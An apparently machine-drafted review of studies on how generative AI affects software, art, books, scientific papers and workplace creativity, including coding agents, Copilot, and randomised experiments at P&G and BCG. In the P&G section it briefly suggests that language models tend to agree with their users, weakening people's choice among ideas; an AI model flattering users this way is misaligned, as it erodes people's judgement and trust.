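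Copilot use raised the code contributed to a project by 5.9%. The number of developers who contributed code rose by 3.4%, and the amount each contributed rose by 2.1%. Together, these two increases account for nearly all of the total, and wider participation accounts for more than half of it. More participants could bring unfamiliar knowledge into a project, which is how many new combinations come about, but Song and colleagues do not report novelty as an outcome.

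Coordination time rose by 8%, and developers discussed code more. Peripheral developers, who are less central to a project, added less code than core developers and caused a larger increase in coordination time. Overall, projects still merged more contributions in good time. But if review is already slow, reviewers are most likely to put off unusual contributions from outsiders.

### Junior and senior developers in company projects

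Unlike most employees, volunteers choose their own tasks. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied contributors to open-source projects owned by US public companies. An earlier version of the paper lists a sample of 26,026 GitHub accounts observed from 2021 to 2023, so the study covers Copilot from its public launch as an autocomplete tool into the first year of its chat assistant.

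Ye had no record of who used Copilot, and instead had ChatGPT score each programming language from 0 to 1 for how much AI tools help with it, with Python at 1. Each developer then received an average of these scores, weighted by the languages they had used before Copilot appeared. Ye compared the quarter of developers with the highest averages with everyone else, before and after the launch in June 2022.

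Developers with high scores became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code to company projects in a given month. The gain in coding was about 9% larger for senior developers (those with GitHub accounts older than the sample's median) than for juniors. In the GitHub study of library combinations, the rise in commits was also concentrated among experienced people.

The results on new projects were the opposite. Highly exposed developers were no more likely to start a project, but the projects they started attracted more interest from other programmers. Projects led by highly exposed juniors were more novel than those led by seniors, as judged by a language model and by comparing their text with earlier work. Ye also estimated each project's value from how the company's share price moved in the three days after its release. High exposure raised the value of projects by all-junior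 teams by 14%, but each senior in a team of five reduced this gain by about 12 percentage points, so two seniors would more than cancel it.

Ye's explanation is that AI has made ordinary code a weaker signal to employers of a junior programmer's ability, so juniors who want a better job turn to creative work, where AI helps less. Senior programmers already have a reputation and can simply take the productivity gain. In support of this, Ye finds that juniors highly exposed to AI changed employers more often. Among those who moved, the more innovative were promoted, while those who only coded were more likely to move to a lower position.

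If that is right, AI can increase novelty without supplying ideas, by changing what people have a reason to work on. But the results on value are fragile. In the May 2025 version, Ye reported a positive share-price reaction to projects from highly exposed teams. In the December 2025 version, the overall reaction is negative and only teams with many juniors gain. A few days' movement in a large company's share price is also a very noisy measure of the value of one piece of free software.

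Differing definitions may partly explain the disagreement with the GitHub study of library combinations, where new combinations rose almost entirely among senior developers. The average account in Ye's sample was more than seven years old, so many of the juniors probably had several years of experience. The studies also measure different outcomes, since a project can have a novel purpose while using the same libraries as other projects.

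Whether senior developers gain is also unsettled. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* reports that AI makes them less productive because it increases maintenance and technical debt, the extra work that hastily written code creates later. Neither Ye nor the Microsoft study could identify which individuals used Copilot.

### From lines of code to releases

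The studies so far have measured commits, projects and the opinions of other programmers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also examined whether the extra code led to more software being released and installed. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools, starting with autocomplete as people used it in 2022. The other two are coding agents from 2025. Sync agents, such as Claude Code, work alongside a developer who watches and approves the changes, while async agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, take a task and return a finished proposal.

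These studies used Microsoft's internal records or traces in public code, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads, to identify when each developer started using a tool. This is a big advantage over studies that had to infer use from a language or a writing style.

They used a matched event study, which tracks people in the weeks around an event and compares them with similar people who did not go through it. The event here was the first use of a tool, and the outcome was how much each person did in the following 30 weeks. Two features of the matching are important:

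- People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so a comparison with typical developers would credit the tool with the busy spell. Demirer and colleagues chose comparison developers who had submitted code on the matching date and who had been similarly active over the 12 weeks before it.
- By 2025, developers who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately. The comparison therefore uses other developers' activity from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

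The next table shows the estimated rise in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, which somebody else usually reviews.

| Weekly outcome | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
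| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none measured | about 30% |

The gains shrink at nearly every step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing and integrating code, which limits the overall gains. The Copilot study found the same pattern in Python packages, where commits rose by 28% to 40% but new releases rose by 10% to 13%.

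The cumulative figures, including the 180% increase in activity, add up effects estimated on different groups of developers, one of them three years before the others, so they don't measure how much any one developer gained. The percentages are averages over people, not code, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains. With sync agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

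To check whether busy periods still inflated the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. After people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, commits stayed about 23% higher, and some of that increase could be a real benefit of the tool. The increase for sync agents was 109%, which suggests that most of their effect on commits does not come from busy periods.

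In the autocomplete estimate, developers who adopted Copilot in 2022 made 36% more commits. In the Python and R study, Yeverechyahu and colleagues estimate that the average Python package had already gained about 32% before June 2022, while GitHub still limited access to Copilot. Both figures could hold only if nearly every contributor used Copilot. Yeverechyahu and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because some contributors did not use the tool, but it seems more likely that something else also contributed to the Python gain.

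Projects and releases are the outcomes most relevant to novelty. "Projects" means the number of different projects, including old ones, that a developer contributed to in a week. Developers who work on more projects have more chances to bring knowledge from one to another, but Demirer and colleagues do not check whether they do. The estimate for releases includes only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, because the method divides by each person's earlier average. It therefore leaves out people who published software for the first time thanks to an agent, who may be the clearest cases of making something new.

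### New apps and their users

Some of those first-time releases appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps each month in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store had added roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month since 2023, and the number reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline ended in early 2025, and the monthly number recovered from about 42,000 to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

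The timing fits the spread of coding agents, although other causes could have contributed. People may have written some of the apps to meet demand for AI products, and growth in Chrome extensions had already picked up in 2024.

Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. When more apps share the same total, the average app gets less use. The share of new apps with almost no audience also grew. On Apple's store, apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% of new releases.

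Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have too little attention to find the good ones. Ratings and downloads also miss some of the value of software, especially of a tool built for a club or a family business, which would never have ten reviewers. The data on agents cover barely a year, which may be too short for users to find a good app.

The app counts don't measure novelty either, because another habit tracker adds as much to the total as the first app of its kind. To find out whether the increase consists of new combinations or copies, a study would have to compare what the new apps do with what older ones already did.

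The share of these gains that reaches users may also change. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The developer data end in March 2026, so they cannot show how much of the work done with more recent models is released.

### Libraries in code that agents write

An agent that writes a whole set of changes also picks the libraries. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents (Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex). The code was in TypeScript (grouped with JavaScript), Python, Go or C#, and came from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The data date from November 2025.

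They distinguished importing a library from adding a dependency, which is an entry in the project's list of outside packages it needs to run. An agent can import a library without adding a dependency if the project already depends on that library or if the library comes with the programming language.

Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a new dependency in only 1.3% (345). About 5,800 pull requests imported a library from outside the language itself, so at most one in 17 of these added a package the project had not already listed. The new dependencies were mostly tools for testing and development, which don't change what a program does for its users.

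This suggests that agents mostly work with the libraries a project already lists. They can still produce new combinations by importing two of these libraries into the same program for the first time. But they seldom add a library from outside the project, which could be combined with every library already there.

The figure may be low partly because many pull requests only fix a bug or change a few lines, which requires no new package. Earlier research that Twist and Zhang cite also found that agents often have trouble installing packages, so they may avoid it, a problem that better tools would remove. Twist and Zhang did not run the same count on pull requests by people, so it isn't clear how much more often people add dependencies. Only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests added one, which is so few for a language known for its many small packages that their counting software may have missed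 some.

The agents also chose a wider variety of libraries than Twist and Zhang had expected from earlier tests of language models. They imported 3,988 different outside libraries, whereas chatbots answering isolated coding questions had tended to reuse a small set. Much of this variety probably comes from the projects, since an agent working on a web shop will use the libraries the shop already uses. The most popular libraries were still very common. The testing library pytest appeared in about 42% of the Python pull requests that imported an outside library, and React, which is used to build web interfaces, appeared in about 36% of the TypeScript ones.

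Agents also make "new to the person" harder to interpret. A programmer who types an import line has at least decided to use that library. If an agent adds the line and the programmer approves the change without reading it closely, researchers using code histories may still count the new combination as the programmer's.

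## Art, books and scientific papers since generative AI

A painting or a novel, unlike a program, has no list of the things it combines. Researchers studying whether AI makes people more innovative outside software therefore have to build their own measure of novelty or settle for counting works and audiences. Studies of art have tried to measure novelty directly. Studies of books and stock images mostly track how many works appear, who makes them and who wants them, and the main study of scientific papers looks at what the papers cite. None of these researchers assigned AI at random.

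### Pictures on an art-sharing website

Text-to-image programs such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make pictures from written descriptions. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied what happened when artists on a large art-sharing website began using these programs. Their data cover more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 people, about 5,800 of whom they could identify as AI users.

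The website encourages artists to disclose their use of AI in a picture's tags. Zhou and Lee identified AI pictures by searching titles and tags for terms such as "Midjourney" and "AI-generated", and included everything posted in the site's AI art communities. They treated the date of an artist's first such picture as the date of adoption, and compared changes after that date with changes among artists who had not adopted AI. Artists who used AI without disclosing it stayed in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

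Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and about 15 in the next. The gain then shrank, but output stayed above its earlier level, and Zhou and Lee put the overall increase at 25%. Viewers also became more likely to mark a picture as a favourite, doing so in about 2% of views before adoption and about 3% six months later. Some of that rise could be a change of audience, since an artist who joins an AI art community reaches people who like AI art.

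To measure novelty, Zhou and Lee had one model write a short description of each picture's subject and another turn the description into a list of numbers, so that similar subjects get similar numbers. They then calculated how far each picture's numbers were from those of all earlier pictures. They did the same for visual style, working from the image itself.

The average novelty of adopters' subjects fell relative to the comparison group, while the novelty of their most unusual subjects rose. The rise was only marginally significant, and only in the first several months. For visual style, both average and peak novelty fell.

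A picture's average distance from all earlier pictures measures how atypical it is, not whether it is new, since a copy of a very strange picture scores almost as high as the original. Newness depends on the distance from the *nearest* earlier picture, which the main results do not include. The peak is also hard to interpret, because someone who posts more has more chances to post something unusual.

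Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists on one site from August 2021 to December 2023. They looked for ideas that were new relative to the site's pictures and a stock of about 21,000 fine-art paintings.

Zhou and colleagues treated each picture's subject as a point in space. If the points were on a sheet of paper with a rubber band stretched around them, those touching the band would be the most extreme ideas so far, and the researchers counted these as new to the world. They used five dimensions instead of two. From late 2022, when an open version of Stable Diffusion came out, AI users' pictures covered a larger and faster-growing space than those of similar artists without AI.

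With their full output, AI users had 2.2% more pictures on the boundary than the comparison group. To find out whether this came from volume alone, Zhou and colleagues randomly discarded about 48% of the AI users' pictures, leaving as many as the comparison artists had made. AI users then had 2.1% fewer pictures on the boundary. The study found no sign that AI helped artists discover new ideas except by letting them make more pictures. Novelty per picture seems to have fallen slightly, whereas on GitHub new combinations of libraries rose roughly in line with commits.

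The study is good evidence about extreme ideas, but its evidence about recombination is weak. A picture that blends two familiar subjects will often lie between them, inside the rubber band, where it doesn't count. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss such combinations, and give Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art as an example.

It also shows a change in who contributes. Before text-to-image tools, the most prolific 10% of the artists who later used AI made nearly 35% of that group's boundary pictures. Their share rose at first, then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top 10% kept a share of more than 30% throughout. Artists who had explored little before AI increased their output most, while those who had already explored a lot hardly changed theirs.

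The evidence is less clear on what happens when people build on each other's AI pictures. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 "remix parties" on the website Artbreeder, where users start from one image and repeatedly modify one another's versions. As a party went on, images became less novel and remixes differed less from the images they were based on. In experiments where people copy one another in a chain, the copies also settle into stable forms, so the pattern may owe little to AI.

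### Books: three times as many titles

Data on new books, like data on new apps, show how many more works AI can bring to market and whether people want them, but not how novel they are. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. The number stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025.

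They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of these books through a commercial AI detector. The share of new titles in which it detected AI was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. A simple calculation gives a similar share. If releases grew from 100,000 to 300,000 a month and all the growth came from AI, AI books would be two thirds of monthly releases.

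Most of the increase was on Amazon. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of new books with an ISBN, the standard identification number that traditional publishers use, fell from 2.74 million to 2.37 million.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality mainly by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. By "quality" they mean whatever makes people buy a book, so an excellent novel that nobody finds would score low. Comparing titles from the same category and month, they estimate that books with detected AI get 61% fewer ratings than books without it. Books with detected AI also have lower star ratings.

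The average quality of new books can fall while the number of good ones rises. Suppose 1,000 new books appear in a month and 100 of them find a decent readership. If releases triple and the share that finds readers drops from 10% to 5%, the average book does worse, but 150 now find readers. Something like this happened on Amazon. In the categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new titles each month were no more popular than before, but the titles ranked below them were more popular. The AI boom seems to have produced more moderately successful books but not more hits.

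Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much more value readers got from new books than they would have if only the books without AI had existed. AI books added 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. Even the top of that range is small for a tripling of output.

The change in who publishes is clearer than any change in what they write. In eight narrow categories, authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their releases, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, those whose earlier books had sold worst were the most likely to use it.

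This selection explains most of the quality gap. In 2023, books that used AI had about 89% fewer ratings than other books in these categories. Reimers and Waldfogel found a gap of about 35% between books by the same author, and it shrank over the next two years. Prior experience with AI did not significantly improve an author's results, so they attribute the narrowing to better models.

Authors who had been publishing before the boom released more books from 2024 on, so new authors did not push them out. In a retitled version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books without AI held steady.

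This study did not measure new combinations, but the categories that grew most give some reason to doubt that the added titles contained many. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel titles as the busiest month of 2022 and about five times as many self-help titles, but only about 1.3 times as many in literature and fiction. A guide to a town that no guidebook had covered would be new, unlike another guide to Rome.

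### Stock images and the artists who compete with AI

Artists, like programmers, may start using AI just when they were about to produce more anyway. A policy change at a large stock-image marketplace, where businesses and journalists license pictures, offers a way to separate the effect of AI from this timing. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned them from content featuring real brands because of copyright concerns.

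Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this as a natural experiment. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market and compared ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand keywords, such as Starbucks, before and after the change. The design is stronger than those for art and books because no individual artist chose the date. But photographers can sell in both kinds of market, so one who switches from tennis balls to coffee shops would change the comparison group too.

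Their estimates have changed considerably. The next table compares the 2025 paper with the abstract of a 2026 talk by Goldberg, published in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Change after the marketplace accepted AI images | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
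| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Estimated quality of new images | +2% | +10% |

The effects go in the same direction in every row, but their sizes differ so much that only the direction deserves much trust. Output and sales rose, and many artists who did not use AI left. Sales by non-AI artists fell by 28% in the 2026 estimate. Goldberg and Lam could not see how many times an image had sold, so the sales figures are based on whether it had ever sold.

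The results on variety differ more than the table suggests. Goldberg and Lam reported in 2025 that variety rose by 28% to 35%, but in 2026 they reported that AI images are heavily concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics, which may limit their value to the market.

Both can be true because of how they measured variety in 2025. They calculated how far new images were from the average image in each market before the change, not how much the new images differed from one another. If every new picture under "tennis ball" showed the same glowing ball floating in space, each would be far from the old average, so measured variety would rise even though the new pictures were all alike. The evidence from this marketplace is therefore strong on volume and on who takes part, but it does not establish that artists are combining more ideas.

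Some of the clearest moves into unfamiliar work came from people competing with AI. Goldberg and Lam found that production without AI shifted into niches. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators*, found something similar on Pixiv, an illustration website where many pictures show characters from franchises such as Pokémon. Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures cut their uploads the most. Those more exposed to AI also avoided the tags that AI pictures tended to use and drew characters from a wider range of franchises, which Kim and colleagues interpret as spreading their risk. An illustrator who takes up a new franchise to spread risk is doing something personally new without using AI, so a study that compared only AI users with non-users would underestimate how much AI had changed what people make.

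It isn't clear why image-makers lost ground and established book authors did not. One possible reason is that a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump will accept any good one, whereas readers follow particular authors.

### Scientific papers and what they cite

Scientists also have to cite the earlier work they draw on. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

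Kusumegi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to estimate whether later abstracts were written with AI help. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the point of adoption. After that, adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted.

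These numbers probably overstate the effect of AI. The detector can detect that a researcher has adopted AI only in a month when they post a paper, and someone who posts ten papers a year has ten chances to be flagged. The detected adoption date will therefore tend to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that when researchers adopt AI may depend on their productivity, and that the detector misses people who heavily edit what the AI writes.

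The gains differed by language background, which the researchers guessed from authors' names and institutions. On bioRxiv, the estimated increase was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. On arXiv, it was 43% for this group, compared with 24% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If AI mainly removes the difficulty of writing in a second language, a larger share of the world's papers will come from people who faced that difficulty. This could bring unfamiliar ideas into science, but Kusumegi and colleagues did not test whether it does.

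An increase in the number of papers does not necessarily mean an increase in good ones. Among papers with no detected AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to have done so. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Polished prose has become a worse guide to a paper's quality, so editors may find it harder to spot the unusual paper worth publishing.

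The results most relevant to new combinations are about what people read and cite. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers around February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing. After the launch, people who arrived from Bing opened books at a 26% higher rate than people who arrived from Google, and the papers they opened were about two months newer. Some of this change may have occurred because the chatbot attracted a different kind of person to Bing.

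The papers' references changed in the same direction. After adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the difference on SSRN was not statistically significant. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger and had 2.3% fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI leads researchers to a more diverse body of knowledge, contrary to the common worry that it would keep recommending the same famous papers.

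That reading fits the direction of the results, but the changes are small. Younger works have also had less time to collect citations, so the last two findings may partly reflect the same change. The findings describe the average cited work, not how varied the cited works are. If every author in a field moved to the same few recent papers, the average age of references would fall while the field became less diverse. The study shows greater output and slightly different sources, but it doesn't show whether authors cite combinations of works that nobody had cited together before.

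Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists who use AI of any kind publish more, but that the range of topics in their fields narrows, a less encouraging result for science as a whole. Most of that AI is not generative. It includes many machine-learning methods for analysing data, such as classifying images, so the finding does not measure the effects of chatbots specifically.

Both results can be true. A biologist may find and cite a wider range of papers with a chatbot's help and still choose the same research question as a hundred other biologists, perhaps because that question comes with a large dataset on which AI methods work well. Each person's references would then become more varied while the field's topics became less varied. Generative AI might narrow topics in a similar way, but it may also help people in fields with little data, so the older pattern may not repeat.

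### The disowned study of a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a paper on the introduction of an AI tool in a materials laboratory. The paper was widely cited and seemed to supply the direct evidence that all these studies lack on AI and invention inside a real research organisation.

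MIT has since concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. The university carried out a confidential internal review after receiving allegations about the paper, according to its statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025). It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Stanford's list *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* quotes MIT as having "no confidence in the veracity of the research".

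Its results are therefore not evidence for or against any effect of AI on innovation, even if they fit with other findings. Articles and reviews from before May 2025 may still cite them, so any summary that relies on them needs checking.

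## Randomised experiments on creativity inside companies

The studies of programmers, artists, authors and scientists had to infer what people would have done without AI. Several companies have instead let researchers randomly choose which staff would work with it. But the outcomes are narrower, because most of these researchers asked judges to grade what people produced in a day or a week rather than counting combinations in years of code or pictures.

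### New product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Procter & Gamble (P&G) is a consumer goods company with business units such as baby care, grooming and oral care. Its product ideas usually start in very small teams that combine research and development (R&D) and commercial staff. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) copied this routine in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in a pair of one R&D and one commercial employee, with or without an AI tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

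Participants worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product, its packaging or its presentation in shops. They wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal, knowing that the best proposals would go to the heads of their units. Those given AI first had an hour's training in using it, so the experiment estimates the combined effect of the tool and the training.

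Experts with business and technical backgrounds then graded each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Each proposal had more than three graders on average. The table gives quality as the difference from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Group | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top 10% | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
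| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Compared with working alone without AI, working with a colleague raised the average grade by about 6.3%, and working alone with AI raised it by about 9.6%.

It is less clear that AI helped the pairs. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Dell'Acqua and colleagues emphasise that pairs with AI were roughly three times as likely as people working alone without it to produce a proposal in the top 10% (about 19 of 126 pairs against 9 of 154 individuals). But about 11 of the 115 pairs without AI did so too, and the difference between pairs with and without AI is again not statistically significant (p =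 0.19).

AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, and longer proposals can impress judges. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and quality among people without AI, but few of those people are likely to have written 900 words, so this is weak evidence about proposals that long. The five starting ideas were also of higher quality when people had AI, before anyone had developed them, which is better evidence that the gain in quality didn't come only from length.

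The experts also graded novelty and feasibility. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used these grades as a check and report that they confirm the main findings. But the main analysis uses overall quality, so the experiment is better evidence that AI improved people's ideas than that it made them more novel.

### Ideas from the other side of the company

The same judges rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where low scores meant a commercial idea about marketing or customers. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and both groups produced ideas across the whole range. Technical and commercial proposals were of similar quality, so people's ideas did not get worse when they moved outside their own field.

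Without AI, an R&D employee in oral care might propose a new bristle, and a commercial employee might propose a new way of selling toothbrushes. With AI, each might propose a new bristle together with a reason for customers to want it. Comparing such proposals is the closest any of the company experiments comes to testing whether AI helps people combine knowledge from different fields.

The change among pairs was less clear. Without AI, their proposals tended to cluster at the technical or the commercial end, perhaps because one partner dominated. With AI, they formed a single group in the middle. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measure this with a bimodality coefficient, which is higher when a distribution has two peaks. The coefficient was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. But a flat distribution has a coefficient of about 0.556, so the evidence for two peaks among the 115 pairs without AI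 is weak.

The result for individuals has two possible explanations. AI may have given people enough knowledge of the other field to use it in their own thinking, or the model may have written proposals that mixed technical and commercial points regardless of who used it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted the sentences in each final proposal that were at least 90% similar to sentences the AI had written. By this measure, a substantial share of participants took more than 75% of their text from the AI, and some took none.

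Whether employees use AI to learn about another department's field or just pass on the model's text, the company receives a proposal that draws on both fields. An employee who now understands the other department's problems can use that knowledge again, while one who passed on the text may be unable to defend the proposal in a meeting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues leave open whether AI builds people's knowledge or only gives them temporary access to it.

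The scale also can't identify a new combination, because a middle score could mean that a proposal joins a technical advance to a commercial insight or that it has little of either. The researchers did not compare proposals with each employee's earlier ideas or with products already on sale, so we can't tell which proposals were new to the employee or to the world.

The result could mean that collective diversity rose or fell. R&D and commercial staff became more alike, which removes one source of difference between their ideas. But people within each profession seem to have covered a wider range of ideas than before.

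### Generating ideas and choosing among them

Because every participant at P&G had to write exactly five ideas, Dell'Acqua and colleagues could separate the quality of people's ideas from the number they produced. Average quality rose with AI. The gap between a person's best and worst ideas stayed about the same, so AI seems to have improved good and bad ideas by similar amounts.

The P&G result differs from that of the art website, where AI users came up with more new ideas only because they made more pictures. The P&G result is about quality rather than novelty, and a better idea for a razor may be no more unusual than a worse one. P&G's limit of five ideas also removed the advantage of making more, so the experiment may understate what people would gain if they could ask for fifty.

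People with AI were worse at choosing which idea to develop. They picked their best idea roughly 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% expected from picking at random. The final proposals were still better with AI, because a second-best idea from a better set could beat the best idea from a weaker one.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer two explanations. Language models tend to agree with their users, while a human colleague is more likely to object. People may also find it harder to judge an idea they did not fully think through themselves. The researchers don't know whether participants asked the AI which idea to choose, so the experiment can't show whether the AI gave bad advice or people paid less attention.

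Participants with AI were also less confident in their work. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect to rank in the top 10%, although their proposals were better on average.

### Consultants, a new shoe and a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports an earlier experiment that Dell'Acqua also led, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It shows how much worse AI can make people's judgement. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do well. It is "jagged" because tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it.

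Of the consultants, 385 had to invent a shoe for a neglected market or sport and plan its launch. They answered up to 18 questions, from proposing at least ten ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but anyone who relied on it without reading the interview notes carefully would choose the wrong brand.

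For each task, the researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One had no AI, one had the 2023 version of GPT-4, and one had the same model plus videos and documents on how to use it. Three graders marked each answer in the shoe task from 1 to 10.

| Group | Shoe task: average grade | Brand task: correct advice | Brand task: grade for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84% | 5.86 |
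| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 5.86 | 60% | 7.33 |

In the shoe task, GPT-4 raised the average grade by 30%, or by 34% with the overview. Consultants with AI also answered more questions and reached the last one about 20 minutes sooner. Grades rose for creative, analytical, writing and persuasion questions, and the gains were almost the same after controlling for spelling and grammar mistakes.

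The gain is about three times as large as the 9.6% at P&G, but the sizes are hard to compare. Before the experiment, the researchers tested the shoe task to make sure GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple instructions. The shoe was also a hypothetical project, whereas P&G's employees worked on long-standing problems from their own units, which a general model probably knows less about. The BCG result therefore shows how much AI can help with a suitable task rather than a typical one.

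In the brand task, consultants with AI were on average 19 percentage points less likely to give the right advice. Their answers were also more coherent, so a reader who didn't know the correct answer could easily have preferred the wrong ones. The group that received the overview on using GPT-4 did worst, although the gap between the two AI groups is small enough to be partly chance.

The 2023 model's mistakes may not be a good guide to what AI gets wrong today. Models have improved a great deal since the experiment, which took place nearly three years before the paper's formal publication in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). A current system might notice the clue in the interviews, but people will still have trouble knowing which tasks are beyond its abilities.

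In its own article on the experiment, BCG reports that around 90% of participants improved on the product task and converged on a performance 40% higher than that of people without GPT-4. The published paper gives a smaller average gain of 32% and shows no convergence in the grades, whose standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview.

Grades don't measure how similar the ideas were. Two consultants might earn the same grade for a boot for ice fishing and a shoe for nurses, or different grades for two versions of the same boot. The same problem applies to the P&G experiment, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues answer the concern about homogenisation by pointing out that the gap in quality between the best and worst ideas did not shrink. The ideas could become more similar in content while their grades stayed just as far apart.

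### A week with ChatGPT at a Chinese consulting firm

*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted during people's ordinary work rather than in a product workshop or case exercise. In August 2023, a randomly chosen half of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm in China received ChatGPT accounts to use as they chose in their jobs for about a week. The employees worked in technology, sales and consulting, or administration. ChatGPT was not directly available in China, so the firm's accounts created a real difference in access between the groups. The company told users not to share or discuss the accounts. Usage logs show an average of about 34 uses per person.

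Sun and colleagues measured creativity in two ways. Supervisors, who did not know about the experiment, rated how creative each employee had been that week. Two outside raters graded the novelty and usefulness of each employee's written answer to a question about how companies could protect staff privacy when they use digital devices. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in standard deviations |
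|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, by supervisors | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty of the answer | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
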